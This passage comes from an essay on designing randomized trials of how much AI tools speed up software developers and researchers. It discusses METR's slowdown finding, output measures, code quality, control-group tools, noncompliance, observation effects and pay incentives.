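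A trial could test the effect of familiarity directly by pairing developers and having each do some tasks in their own project and some in their partner's, with AI allowed on a random subset of tasks in each project. Until someone does this, METR's 19% slowdown is best read as a result for maintainers working on their own code.

### Counting whatever gets done

Researchers who count completed work don't need a list of tasks, so they can study thousands of people without disturbing them. But people can split AI-assisted work into smaller pieces. A developer who does the same work in 13 pull requests a week instead of 10 appears to produce 30% more. Splitting work can also inflate commit counts.

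Counting pull requests can also miss real gains. If an agent makes it easy to write a whole feature at once, a developer may submit one large pull request instead of three small ones. Researchers have to look at the contents to tell whether the amount of work changed or only how it was divided.

The gains from AI appear smaller the further a measure is from the code itself. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is an observational study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, who chose for themselves whether and when to adopt AI. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows developers' estimated output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

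| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for users. Depending on which row is used, one could report that AI multiplied developers' output by 17 or raised it by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of a stage is

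Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When code (X) and human effort (H) are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. If code could fully replace human effort, doubling X would raise Y to 1.5.

The bottleneck is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. If much of the extra code is padding, the gains would shrink between lines of code and pull requests even without a bottleneck. If each release now contains more improvements, counting releases understates the gain. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. This is some evidence against a large hidden gain, though new apps may take time to find users.

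The multiples may be too high because nobody randomized adoption. A developer about to start a big project has a reason to get an AI agent and would have written more code anyway. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier and over the 12 weeks before it. They found no difference in trends before adoption. As a check, they also repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. These steps rule out many explanations, but matching on past activity can't fully account for plans that a developer hasn't yet acted on. The shrinkage from row to row is probably more reliable than any single multiple, because a burst of enthusiasm would likely raise the multiples in several rows at once.

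### Doing more within a task

Even with a fixed list of tasks, developers have some choice in how much they do for each one. One developer in METR's study said that without AI he probably wouldn't have put so much effort into getting a project's Python tooling right. Another said that AI made some tedious changes worth doing. If AI leads people to do more, a task can take longer even though they are working faster.

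This could greatly affect METR's result. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. If all of the extra code was useful work, the time ratio for the same amount of work would be 1.19/1.47 = 0.81, and the 19% slowdown would become a 19% saving. If only half of it was useful, the ratio would be 0.96.

There are good reasons not to make this correction. The 47% could be due to chance, AI code is often wordier, and METR couldn't separate lines written by developers or their AI tools from files generated by other software. Becker and colleagues asked developers afterwards whether AI had expanded the scope of their tasks. Those who said yes were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks had caused the slowdown. But these are rough self-reports from 16 people, so scope may still have had some effect.

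A future trial could reduce the uncertainty by having developers write down, before random assignment, what the finished change must include. Programmers who don't know which condition each change came from could then read the changes and judge how much was added. As with the researcher's website, extra work that people do only because AI made it easy shouldn't necessarily count in full.

### Faster work that costs time later

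People can also save time by accepting worse work, and whether a trial detects this depends on when it stops timing them. Suppose a developer without AI needs 100 minutes to write code that passes its tests and another 20 to bring it up to the project's standards. With AI, she passes the tests after 60 minutes but needs 50 more to clean up the code. The ratio of her time with AI to her time without it is 0.60 if timing stops when the tests pass, and 110/120 = 0.92 if it stops when the code is ready to merge.

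METR used the later finish point. All of its developers said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. METR looked at the pull requests and saw no obvious difference in quality between the conditions. The strict standard probably turned flaws in the AI's code into extra working time, which the trial measured, but the trial couldn't detect problems that appear only when someone has to change the code months later.

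In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes and submitted 76 solutions, about half of them written with AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

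| Outcome of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend the code | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average score for code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so AI-written code could take 22% longer to extend. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write and 150 hours to maintain. If AI saves 30 hours of writing time but makes maintenance take 22% longer, the extra 33 hours outweigh the saving. The experiment had too few participants to rule out an increase that large. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 in the second phase.

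Random assignment determined who received which code, but not who wrote code with AI. In the first phase, the AI group consisted of developers who already liked working with AI, and it included somewhat more Java beginners. The AI users' median time was 31% shorter, but this is an observational result. The researchers adjusted statistically for Java skill and habitual AI use, but other differences between the developers may have affected the code they passed on.

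Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so that phase excluded the worst code from both groups. About a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of their times are estimates they gave later, to the nearest half hour.

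AI users added an average of 643 lines in the first phase, compared with 216 for the others. Four submissions account for most of the AI group's lines. The largest had 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of which were comments, tests and a library. Without those four, the AI group's average falls to about 186 lines. Typical AI use therefore didn't produce more code in this experiment, but a team that merged one of the four large submissions would have a lot more code to maintain.

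One small change to a small application may also be too little for problems to build up. Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor. Development sped up, but the code became more complex and automatic checkers issued more warnings. That study is observational too. A stronger experiment would randomly assign AI in the first phase as well, and have several developers extend each program in turn.

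### Reproducing a result and finding its errors

Researchers who check other people's work face a similar problem, because they can reproduce a published number without noticing that the code behind it is wrong. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured both reproduction and error detection at seven one-day events in 2024. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three, and then assigned each team to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as an assistant, or to let ChatGPT lead with little human input.

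Each team received a published social science article with its data and code and had up to seven hours to reproduce certain results, look for coding errors and propose up to two further tests of whether the findings held up. The organizers had included articles with errors they had found earlier but not made public, so they could check whether a team missed a known error, which is rarely possible in everyday work.

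Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time and AI-assisted teams 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also similar on most other outcomes, including time, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. If the researchers had recorded only time and successful reproduction, they would have concluded that the assistant made no difference. The AI-led teams did worse on every count, reproducing only 37% of the results, taking longer and missing more errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues report that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones.

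The trial doesn't show why the assisted teams missed errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time on prompts instead of reading. The participants also had little to gain from extra effort, since they became coauthors regardless of how well their team did.

The 2024 results are weak evidence of what current agents would miss. In the trial by Nadgir and colleagues, a newer agent cut the time needed to reproduce a result by about half, whereas ChatGPT had saved none. But that trial measured reproduction time, not whether a researcher who works twice as fast still notices a wrongly merged dataset. Repeating the replication games with today's agents would help answer that question.

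Missed errors can waste more time than AI saves. Suppose that checking a paper takes seven hours by hand and four with AI, that one paper in five contains a major error, and that AI lowers the chance of finding it from 60% to 50%. Reviewers then miss one more error in every 50 papers. If each missed error wastes 200 hours of other people's work, the average loss is four hours per paper, more than the three hours AI saved.

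## What should each group be allowed to use?

Uplift depends on which tools the comparison group has. A developer with a new coding agent may be much faster than one without AI, but only a little faster than one with last year's agent. Researchers therefore have to decide which tools to allow in each condition and find out which ones participants used.

### What the comparison group has

Even people without AI have some technology. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had code-completion software long before Copilot, so trials of Copilot measured what it added to those older tools. The table below gives invented times for a task that takes 48 minutes with a new coding agent.

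| The control group may use | Their time | Time ratio for the new agent | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI at all | 100 min | 0.48 | How much time does AI save in total? |
| Ordinary web search, with AI summaries | 96 min | 0.50 | What do AI tools add to a normal search? |
| A general chatbot | 80 min | 0.60 | What does the agent add for people who have a chatbot? |
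| Last year's agent | 64 min | 0.75 | How much does the upgrade save? |

The agent reduces the time taken by 52% in the first row and 25% in the last, and both figures are correct. The ambiguity also matters for policy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the people in the comparison already have AI.

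METR's first trial was closest to the second row. On AI-disallowed tasks, Becker and colleagues barred even autocomplete based on language models, but permitted search engines, some of which use AI, and older kinds of autocomplete. Developers could search in both conditions, so the trial measured the effect of having AI tools as well as search.

The effect of a rule about allowed tools can change as the tools change. The control group in the 2022 Copilot trial could use web search and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so a control group allowed to use ordinary search now has some access to AI.

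Researchers who want a control group without any AI have to block the AI summaries in search results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks, with or without access to AI chatbots. Both groups used study laptops, and firewalls kept the control group from reaching chatbots and AI summaries. A rule against AI is easier to break without a firewall. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a small study of how programmers change unfamiliar code, one of the five participants without AI opened search summaries twice by mistake. The researchers kept this participant's data because the summaries apparently hadn't helped.

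Blocking summaries makes sense if the aim is to measure the total effect of AI. A company that wants to know whether to buy a coding agent should leave summaries on, because its developers will have them anyway.

A general chatbot is the natural comparison for a specialised tool. If people do equally well with either, the specialised tool adds little, but AI may still help both groups a great deal. A registered trial of an AI tool that gives detailed feedback on research papers plans to recruit 504 PhD students and junior economists. According to the registration's abstract, the control group gets access to a general-purpose AI, but elsewhere in the registration the control group works as usual, which may include some use of general chatbots. These are different comparisons, because some economists rarely use a chatbot unless someone gives them one.

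Giving the control group last year's tools would get around developers' refusal to work without AI. Researchers could then estimate the new tools' effect relative to no AI by multiplying the results of successive trials. In the table, the time ratio is 0.64 for last year's agent relative to no AI and 0.75 for the new agent relative to last year's, which gives 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48 for the new agent relative to no AI. This assumes that the trials cover similar people and tasks, and that the old agent still helps people as much as it did when it was new.

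This method requires larger trials because the effect of an upgrade is smaller than the total effect. In this example, a trial needs about 6.5 times as many tasks to detect the upgrade's effect equally reliably. Errors also accumulate from one trial to the next. If each trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale, the product of four estimates has a standard error of 0.20 on the same scale.

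A series of upgrade trials can also hide how much AI has improved in total. If each year's agent takes 25% less time than the last, every trial finds a ratio of 0.75, while the ratio relative to no AI falls from 0.75 to 0.56 and then 0.42. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that comparisons with a shifting reference point risk this kind of "boiling frog" problem.

### Free choice, one tool or compulsory use

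METR let the developers choose their AI tools, but supplied 13 of them with Cursor Pro, the paid version of the Cursor code editor. The other three had their own subscriptions. Free choice resembles normal work, but it means the 19% slowdown is an estimate for a mixture of tools rather than for any one model. Developers used some version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23% and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 11%.

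Letting participants choose their tools can also change more than their access to AI. Some of METR's developers used Cursor for AI-allowed tasks but a different editor, such as PyCharm, for AI-disallowed ones. If they were slower in Cursor because they didn't know its shortcuts, the measured effect of AI would include that slowdown. This probably doesn't explain METR's result, since developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still slowed down by 24%. Google's trial, by Paradis and colleagues, avoided the problem by having all the engineers use the same editor and instructing them to turn its AI features on or off.

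Supplying a single tool makes the treatment much easier to describe and repeat. Nadgir and colleagues supplied Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, running GPT-5.4 at the "extra high" reasoning setting. Participants worked in the same software environment with and without AI, and the system logged their AI sessions automatically. But people may perform worse with the supplied tool than with their own. If a developer takes 100 minutes without AI, 70 with her usual agent and 85 with the supplied one, the trial will measure a saving of 15 minutes, half of what she gets in everyday work.

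The supplied tool may also be out of date. Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 software engineers two short tasks using a programming library that was new to them. They gave half of the engineers a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and prompted them to use it. The engineers with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the others took 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

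The assistant could write correct code for both tasks on request, so the model's age isn't the main reason for the small saving. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, only four people left all the coding to it, and they took 19.5 minutes on average. Seven asked it only about concepts, and some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. Everyone knew a quiz on the library would follow, which was a good reason to do some of the work themselves. The trial is therefore better evidence about people trying to learn than about people who only want to finish.

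Researchers could also make AI use compulsory. This ensures a large contrast between the conditions, but the saving shrinks if people have to use AI on tasks where it slows them down, as in the first section's example.

Requiring AI use is most informative as a third condition, alongside allowing AI and forbidding it. If tasks take longer when AI is required than when it is optional, developers are choosing well when to skip it. If tasks take longer when AI is optional than when it is forbidden, as in METR's first trial, developers are choosing badly when to use it. Splitting the same number of tasks three ways instead of two raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%.

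### Training and experience

People need practice to use AI well. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from it at first but possibly much more after six months. In METR's first trial, 93% of the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR trained each developer in a 30-minute call, which also covered the rules of the trial. To pass, a developer had to get Cursor's agent to edit a file in their own project, accept a change and undo one. METR later watched some of the recordings and sent developers tips, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files.

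That is enough to learn the tool's controls but hardly enough to learn which tasks to give the AI. Becker and colleagues found little evidence that inexperience had caused the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and the slowdown didn't shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use.

The one apparent exception was the group with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, a single developer who took about 25% less time with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including him moves the group's estimate from a 25% time saving to roughly zero.

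The 25% was weak evidence even before the correction, because estimates for single developers are very noisy. If AI had slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19%, about one of them would still have appeared to save 25% or more by chance.

The correction doesn't show that experience is useless either. Developers averaged only about 20 hours of AI-allowed work, so most of those new to Cursor could not have reached 50 hours during the trial. The few who had already reached 50 hours may have differed from the others in many ways. To measure the effect of practice, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by giving half the developers a month with the tool before the trial starts.

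Who gets the training also matters. In the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, only the group with Copilot watched a short video about it, so the result combines the effects of the tool and the video. Google's engineers reviewed the AI features before they knew which group they were in. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in AI use before random assignment. Even so, some people in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of laboratory work.

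### When people don't keep to their condition

Developers in METR's trial used AI in 83.6% of the labelled screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks and in 3 of the 54 recordings (about 6%) of AI-disallowed tasks, a difference of about 78 percentage points. At least one of the three violations seems to have been an accident.

The 19% slowdown describes access to AI. The same correction as for Microsoft's Copilot trial converts it into an effect of use:

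effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in the share of tasks with AI use.

If permission made no difference to AI use on some tasks, and had no other effect on them, the whole slowdown must come from the remaining tasks, so it must be larger on those than the average over all tasks. METR's effect is 0.174 on the log scale. Dividing it by 0.776 gives 0.224, and e^0.224 is 1.25. Using AI thus slowed developers by 25%, while having access to it slowed them by 19%. The confidence interval widens from 2–39% to 3–53%.

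The correction assumes that permission to use AI affects working time only through actual use. This would be false if, for example, a developer spent ten minutes deciding whether to use AI and then did the task by hand. The correction also assumes that no developer would use AI on a task only if it was forbidden, which seems safe. The 25% applies only to tasks for which permission determined whether the developer used AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of requiring her to use AI on tasks she prefers to do by hand.

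The correction also assumes that the recorded tasks are typical of the others. Forbidden use may be more common in the unrecorded tasks, since a developer who intends to break the rule can leave the recorder off. The 16.4% also comes from 44 recordings, so the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 30%, which would put the corrected slowdown between about 22% and 31%.

A more serious problem is that the 16.4% figure leaves out autocomplete. Becker and colleagues report that developers used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, so many of the tasks counted as done without AI probably involved some. If every AI-allowed task involved at least autocomplete, the difference in use would be 94 points and the corrected slowdown 20%. The corrected figure therefore depends on whether a few suggested lines of code count as using AI. The 19% figure doesn't depend on that definition,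 so it is the better one to quote for METR's trial. The correction is more useful when a trial offers one clearly defined tool and many people don't use it.

Sorting people by what they used is easier than making the correction, but it doesn't replace it. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) randomly assigned 18 students to a specialised testing tool or a general-purpose AI, nine to each. One student assigned to the testing tool used only the general-purpose AI, and the researchers moved that student to the other group for the analysis.

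Moving even one person between groups can make one tool seem faster when both are equally good. For example, each group might have eight people who take 60 minutes and one who takes 100, so both average about 64 minutes. If the slow person in the specialised-tool group gives up on the tool and the researchers move him to the other group, the averages become 60 and 68 minutes, and the specialised tool seems to save about 12% of the time.

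Forbidden use is harder to detect without recordings. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 31% of the control group left the page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the control group and suspected another 7% because the length of their text had jumped. By this estimate, AI use differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups, so using the AI probably had a larger effect than the difference between the groups shows. People who typed out an AI answer by hand could have escaped notice.

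It also helps to ask participants whether they used AI. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about amnesty periods after a trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional AI use despite the firewalls. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Excluding such participants is a reasonable check, but the main result should still include everyone.

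### Tools that change during the trial

The AI being tested may change during a trial that lasts months. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which ran from late June to late August 2025, the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. GPT-5 became available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. METR's late-2025 trial had a less visible change, because coding agents became more widely used over the year.

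If everyone in the AI group gets a new model at the same time partway through the trial, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it no longer measures the effect of a single model. Suppose AI makes no difference during the first half of a trial and saves 20% during the second. The overall result would be a saving of about 10%, which is wrong for both the old model and the new one. Researchers can analyze the two halves separately, because random assignment holds within each, but each estimate uses half as much data. Becker and colleagues split their results by month, and the intervals for January and May were too wide to fit on the chart.

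If some participants in the AI group get a new model earlier than others, they aren't all receiving the same treatment. Differences in their results may then reflect the model, their skill or their tasks, and the researchers may not know who had which version.

Fixing the version for the whole trial prevents this, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it. But a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this happened while a study was being planned. The model began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. Providers can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or connected tools. Researchers therefore need a guarantee from the provider that the system won't change, or a model they can run on their own computers.

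In a trial of a few days, there is little reason not to fix the version of the AI tool. Over six months, developers will see better tools come out and may start using them in secret or stop using the old one. A long trial of everyday work should probably allow upgrades and record which version people used for each task.

Publication adds further delay. The paper on the Copilot trial came out about eight months after the trial ended. Google published its trial about three months after the engineers did the work, and Hong and colleagues published theirs after about six. By the time a trial's results are published, most participants may therefore have replaced the tools it tested.

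Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, according to a METR post on lessons from the trial. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial like this can't inform the decision to release a particular model. The post proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs were fixed, so testing an additional model would have been fairly cheap.

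The post also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out. For developers, this would work best if every group also did some of its tasks with the same older model. Researchers could then tell whether a change in the results came from the new model or the new participants. They could do this only as long as the provider kept the older model available.

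## How do pay and knowing one's condition change the way people work?

In a typical drug trial, half of the patients take the drug and half take an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. The trial is blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who takes which pill. Random assignment only makes the two groups alike at the start, while blinding keeps knowledge of the groups from changing how people behave afterwards.

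A developer in a trial of AI assistance always knows whether she has the assistant, because she types questions to it and reads its answers. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that blinding participants is often infeasible for this reason. A fake assistant with useless answers wouldn't help, because she would notice within minutes, and reading the answers would make her slower than if she had no assistant. The measured effect of AI therefore includes anything people do differently because they know their condition.

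### Which way each bias points

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI when people work normally, so the true time ratio is 0.80. The table shows what a trial would measure if knowing the condition changed some of those times by about 10%.

| What people do | By hand | With AI | Measured ratio | AI looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try harder without AI, to prove they don't need it | 90 min | 80 min | 0.89 | Less useful |
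| Slacken when denied AI | 110 min | 80 min | 0.73 | More useful |
| Use AI where it doesn't help, because the study is about AI | 100 min | 90 min | 0.90 | Less useful |
| Try harder with AI, to make it succeed | 100 min | 72 min | 0.72 | More useful |
| Work faster in both conditions, because of the recording | 90 min | 72 min | 0.80 | The same |

The first of these is called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. More than one bias can affect the same trial, and they may partly cancel each other out.

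If AI had no real effect in METR's early-2025 trial, extra effort could explain the 19% slowdown only if developers took 16% less time than usual on tasks where AI was not allowed. That is possible, but the developers' forecasts give a rough check. The average task took two hours, and the raw average was 34% higher with AI allowed, which implies about 100 minutes without AI and 135 with it allowed. Becker and colleagues report that developers had forecast 106 minutes without AI and 87 with it allowed. Tasks without AI therefore took about as long as forecast, and nearly all of the gap between forecast and actual times was in the AI-allowed tasks. This is weak evidence against extra effort, because people often underestimate how long work will take, so they may need to work harder than usual just to meet a forecast.

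### Overusing AI because the study is about AI

METR was open about the purpose of the trial. Its recruitment notice asked for engineers to test how effective AI tools are, and the instructions welcomed them to a "Human Uplift Pilot". METR paid for most developers' Cursor subscriptions, trained them and asked them to note which models they used and where. The instructions told them to use AI only as much as they found helpful, but a developer could easily conclude that METR wanted her to use it.

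Several developers said afterwards that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI unproductively. In the exit survey, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. In a chart caption, Becker and colleagues write that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible were slowed down more than the others, but in the text they write that the chart shows no clear effect.

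METR's trial was too small to settle whether overuse caused the slowdown. Its overall estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. If we split the tasks into two equal groups, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.16, so one group's time ratio would have to be about 36% higher than the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. If overuse had caused the entire slowdown, with no effect among normal users and a slowdown of around 40% among the rest, the trial would have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it. Developers also weren't randomly assigned to a style of use. Those who experimented may have been less experienced with the tools or had tasks that suited AI less well.

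Overuse of AI is a bias only if the study caused it. A developer who relies too much on AI because she wrongly believes it saves time would probably do the same outside the study, so her slowdown should count toward the result. A wish to please METR is a less likely explanation for the slowdown. The recruitment notice mentioned models greatly speeding up AI research, so a developer trying to meet METR's apparent expectations would have tried to work fast with AI. One participant wrote online that METR hadn't seemed to want any particular result.

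### Working while someone watches

Another participant, who spent about 31 hours on the trial over a month of weekends, published an account of the experience. He wrote that the screen recordings made him feel always "on", so he rarely got distracted. When AI was disallowed, he said, he sat down and coded without interruption on a project he knew well. With AI, he sometimes made a game of repetitive work by trying to get the agent to do everything with as little help as possible, which he found more fun but not faster.

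His account suggests that recording might not affect both conditions equally. Suppose a developer normally takes 120 minutes by hand and 110 with AI, and both figures include 20 minutes of small distractions that she counts as work. When someone records her screen, she cuts out all 20 minutes when working by hand. With AI she saves only 5, because she still has to wait for the agent. The times become 100 and 105 minutes, and the ratio of AI time to manual time rises from 0.92 to 1.05. A trial would then find that AI slows her down, even though it speeds up her ordinary work.

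Being observed may explain part of METR's result, but the evidence for this is thin. Developers generally told METR that recording and the other changes to their routine hadn't affected them much. METR also asked them to log only active time, so long distractions shouldn't have counted in either condition. A future trial could test for an effect by recording a random half of the tasks in each condition and telling developers whether a task is being recorded when they start it. If the ratio of task times between conditions is the same with and without recording, observation isn't biasing the result.

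### Choosing the order of tasks

Developers in METR's trial chose the order of their tasks after seeing which ones allowed AI. If they tended to do the AI-disallowed tasks first, while fresh, AI would look slower than it is. Only a strong preference for that order would matter much.

Suppose tiredness makes tasks take 10% longer in the second half of the day, and developers do 70% of their AI-disallowed tasks but only 30% of their AI-allowed tasks in the first half. Tiredness adds 3% to the average time without AI and 7% to the average time with it, which raises the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed time by about 4%.

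The published account lists the participant's 19 tasks in the order he did them. AI was allowed on seven of the first 11 but only two of the last eight, so he tended to do the AI-disallowed tasks later. The difference is small enough to be chance, and one developer's list can't show what the others did. The direction of any bias depends on why order matters. His order made AI look better than it was if he tired of the project over the month, but worse if he got faster as he settled back into writing code after years of mostly reviewing other people's.

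### Paying by the hour

METR paid developers for the hours they logged, so the records behind its main result also determined their pay. This may have given them no reason to hurry in either condition, and some reason to work slowly. One participant responded to this concern online, saying that he or she had too much other work to drag the tasks out and that the fee had gone to an organisation anyway. METR also planned to limit paid development time to around 40 hours per person. A developer with enough tasks to fill those hours would earn nothing extra by working slowly and would get less of her own project done.

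Even if hourly pay makes people slower, it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. If it lengthens tasks by a share b when AI is disallowed and by a share a when it is allowed,

measured ratio = true ratio × (1 + a)/(1 + b).

The two shares cancel if they are equal. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI, adding 20% to both gives 120 and 96 minutes, and the ratio is still 0.80. Adding 20 minutes to both gives 120 and 100, and the ratio rises to 0.83. If the developer expects the task to take 100 minutes and polishes her work until that time is up, the ratio is 1. The last two kinds of slack hide part or all of a saving, but they can't turn it into a slowdown, which would require people to slow down more with AI than without it.

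Pay and knowing one's condition might change the way people work if AI makes work easier. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, 90 with careful use of AI, and 110 if the developer lets the agent do most of the thinking and repairs the result. Someone on a deadline would choose careful use, but someone paid by the hour may prefer to leave most of the thinking to the agent. Becker and colleagues received mixed reports on whether AI made work easier. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, another "didn't really think about some of the problems", and a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it, perhaps its ease.

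Salaried employees can also choose comfort over speed, so a trial with hourly pay may predict their behaviour fairly well. It is less useful for estimating how much time AI could save when speed matters most.

### Paying by the task, for speed or for quality

Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each completed task but decided against it. They feared that developers would split their work into smaller tasks to collect more bonuses, or lower their standards to finish sooner. The worry about quality is more serious than the worry about splitting, because METR's developers defined their tasks before randomization. Splitting would have made the tasks smaller in both conditions, so the comparison would still have been fair.

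| Payment | Reason to hurry | Main risk to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | None | People take the benefit of AI as ease instead of speed |
| Fixed sum per task | Moderate | People abandon long tasks when AI is disallowed |
| Bonus for speed | Strong | People skip checks, or use AI when it is forbidden |
| Bonus for quality | Weak | People polish more in one condition than in the other |

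A fixed payment per task makes AI-disallowed tasks unattractive. At $300 per task, one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand pays $150 an hour with AI and $15 without it. Many developers would abandon such a task without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Hourly pay avoids this problem, although the rate can still affect who joins.

A speed bonus can make AI look better than it is, because an AI's draft gives people a lot of checking to skip. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a person should check such a draft. The draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes, while a missed error costs someone c minutes later. The checking time that minimises total cost is

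V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R),

as long as q is above q†. Below that, checking isn't worth the time. A person who follows this rule leaves errors in a share q† of the drafts.

With Lijo's illustrative values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. If one draft in five contains an error, the person should check each draft for about 16 minutes. If a speed bonus leads her to act as if a missed error would take up only 60 minutes instead of 600, she checks for 3.5 minutes and leaves errors in 10% of the drafts. Her recorded time falls by about 13 minutes per task, including the repairs she no longer makes, but the extra errors take up about 55 minutes of other people's time. The 13 minutes would appear in the trial as a benefit of AI. A bonus may also lead people to check work they write without AI less carefully, so the bias depends on how much more checking there is to skip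 with AI.

Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives make a trial more like real work, where results matter, but can also tempt people in the control group to cheat. A developer who could lose a bonus because she can't use AI has a good reason to use it secretly.

For developers' own work, hourly pay with a strict quality standard seems to be the best default. For set tasks with a clear answer, researchers could pay a speed bonus only for work that passes an independent check. They could also test whether the pay scheme matters by randomly offering the bonus on half of the tasks in each condition. But in a trial of METR's size, they would probably detect only a very large effect on the time ratio, as they would when comparing styles of use.

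Another option is to fix the working time and measure the result. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active time speeding up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. When the hours are fixed, participants can't earn more by stretching out the work. They can still slack off, but that makes the result worse instead of making the work take longer.

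### What researchers can still hide

Researchers comparing two models can also partly blind participants by putting both models behind the same interface and removing their names. Everyone has an AI assistant, so nobody resents going without one. Experienced users may still recognise a model by its speed or style, or ask it what it is. To check the blinding, researchers can ask participants to guess which model they had. If the guesses are no better than chance, expectations about a particular model can't explain the difference in results.

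When one group has no AI, researchers can still keep the condition from other people involved in the trial.

**Graders** don't need to know how someone produced the work they assess. Lijo recommends that they check finished work from both conditions for errors without being told which is which. This would have been useful in METR's late-2025 trial, in which some developers reported that their code quality, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed between the conditions. AI-written code often has telltale comments, so graders should also guess the condition of each piece to test whether the blinding worked.

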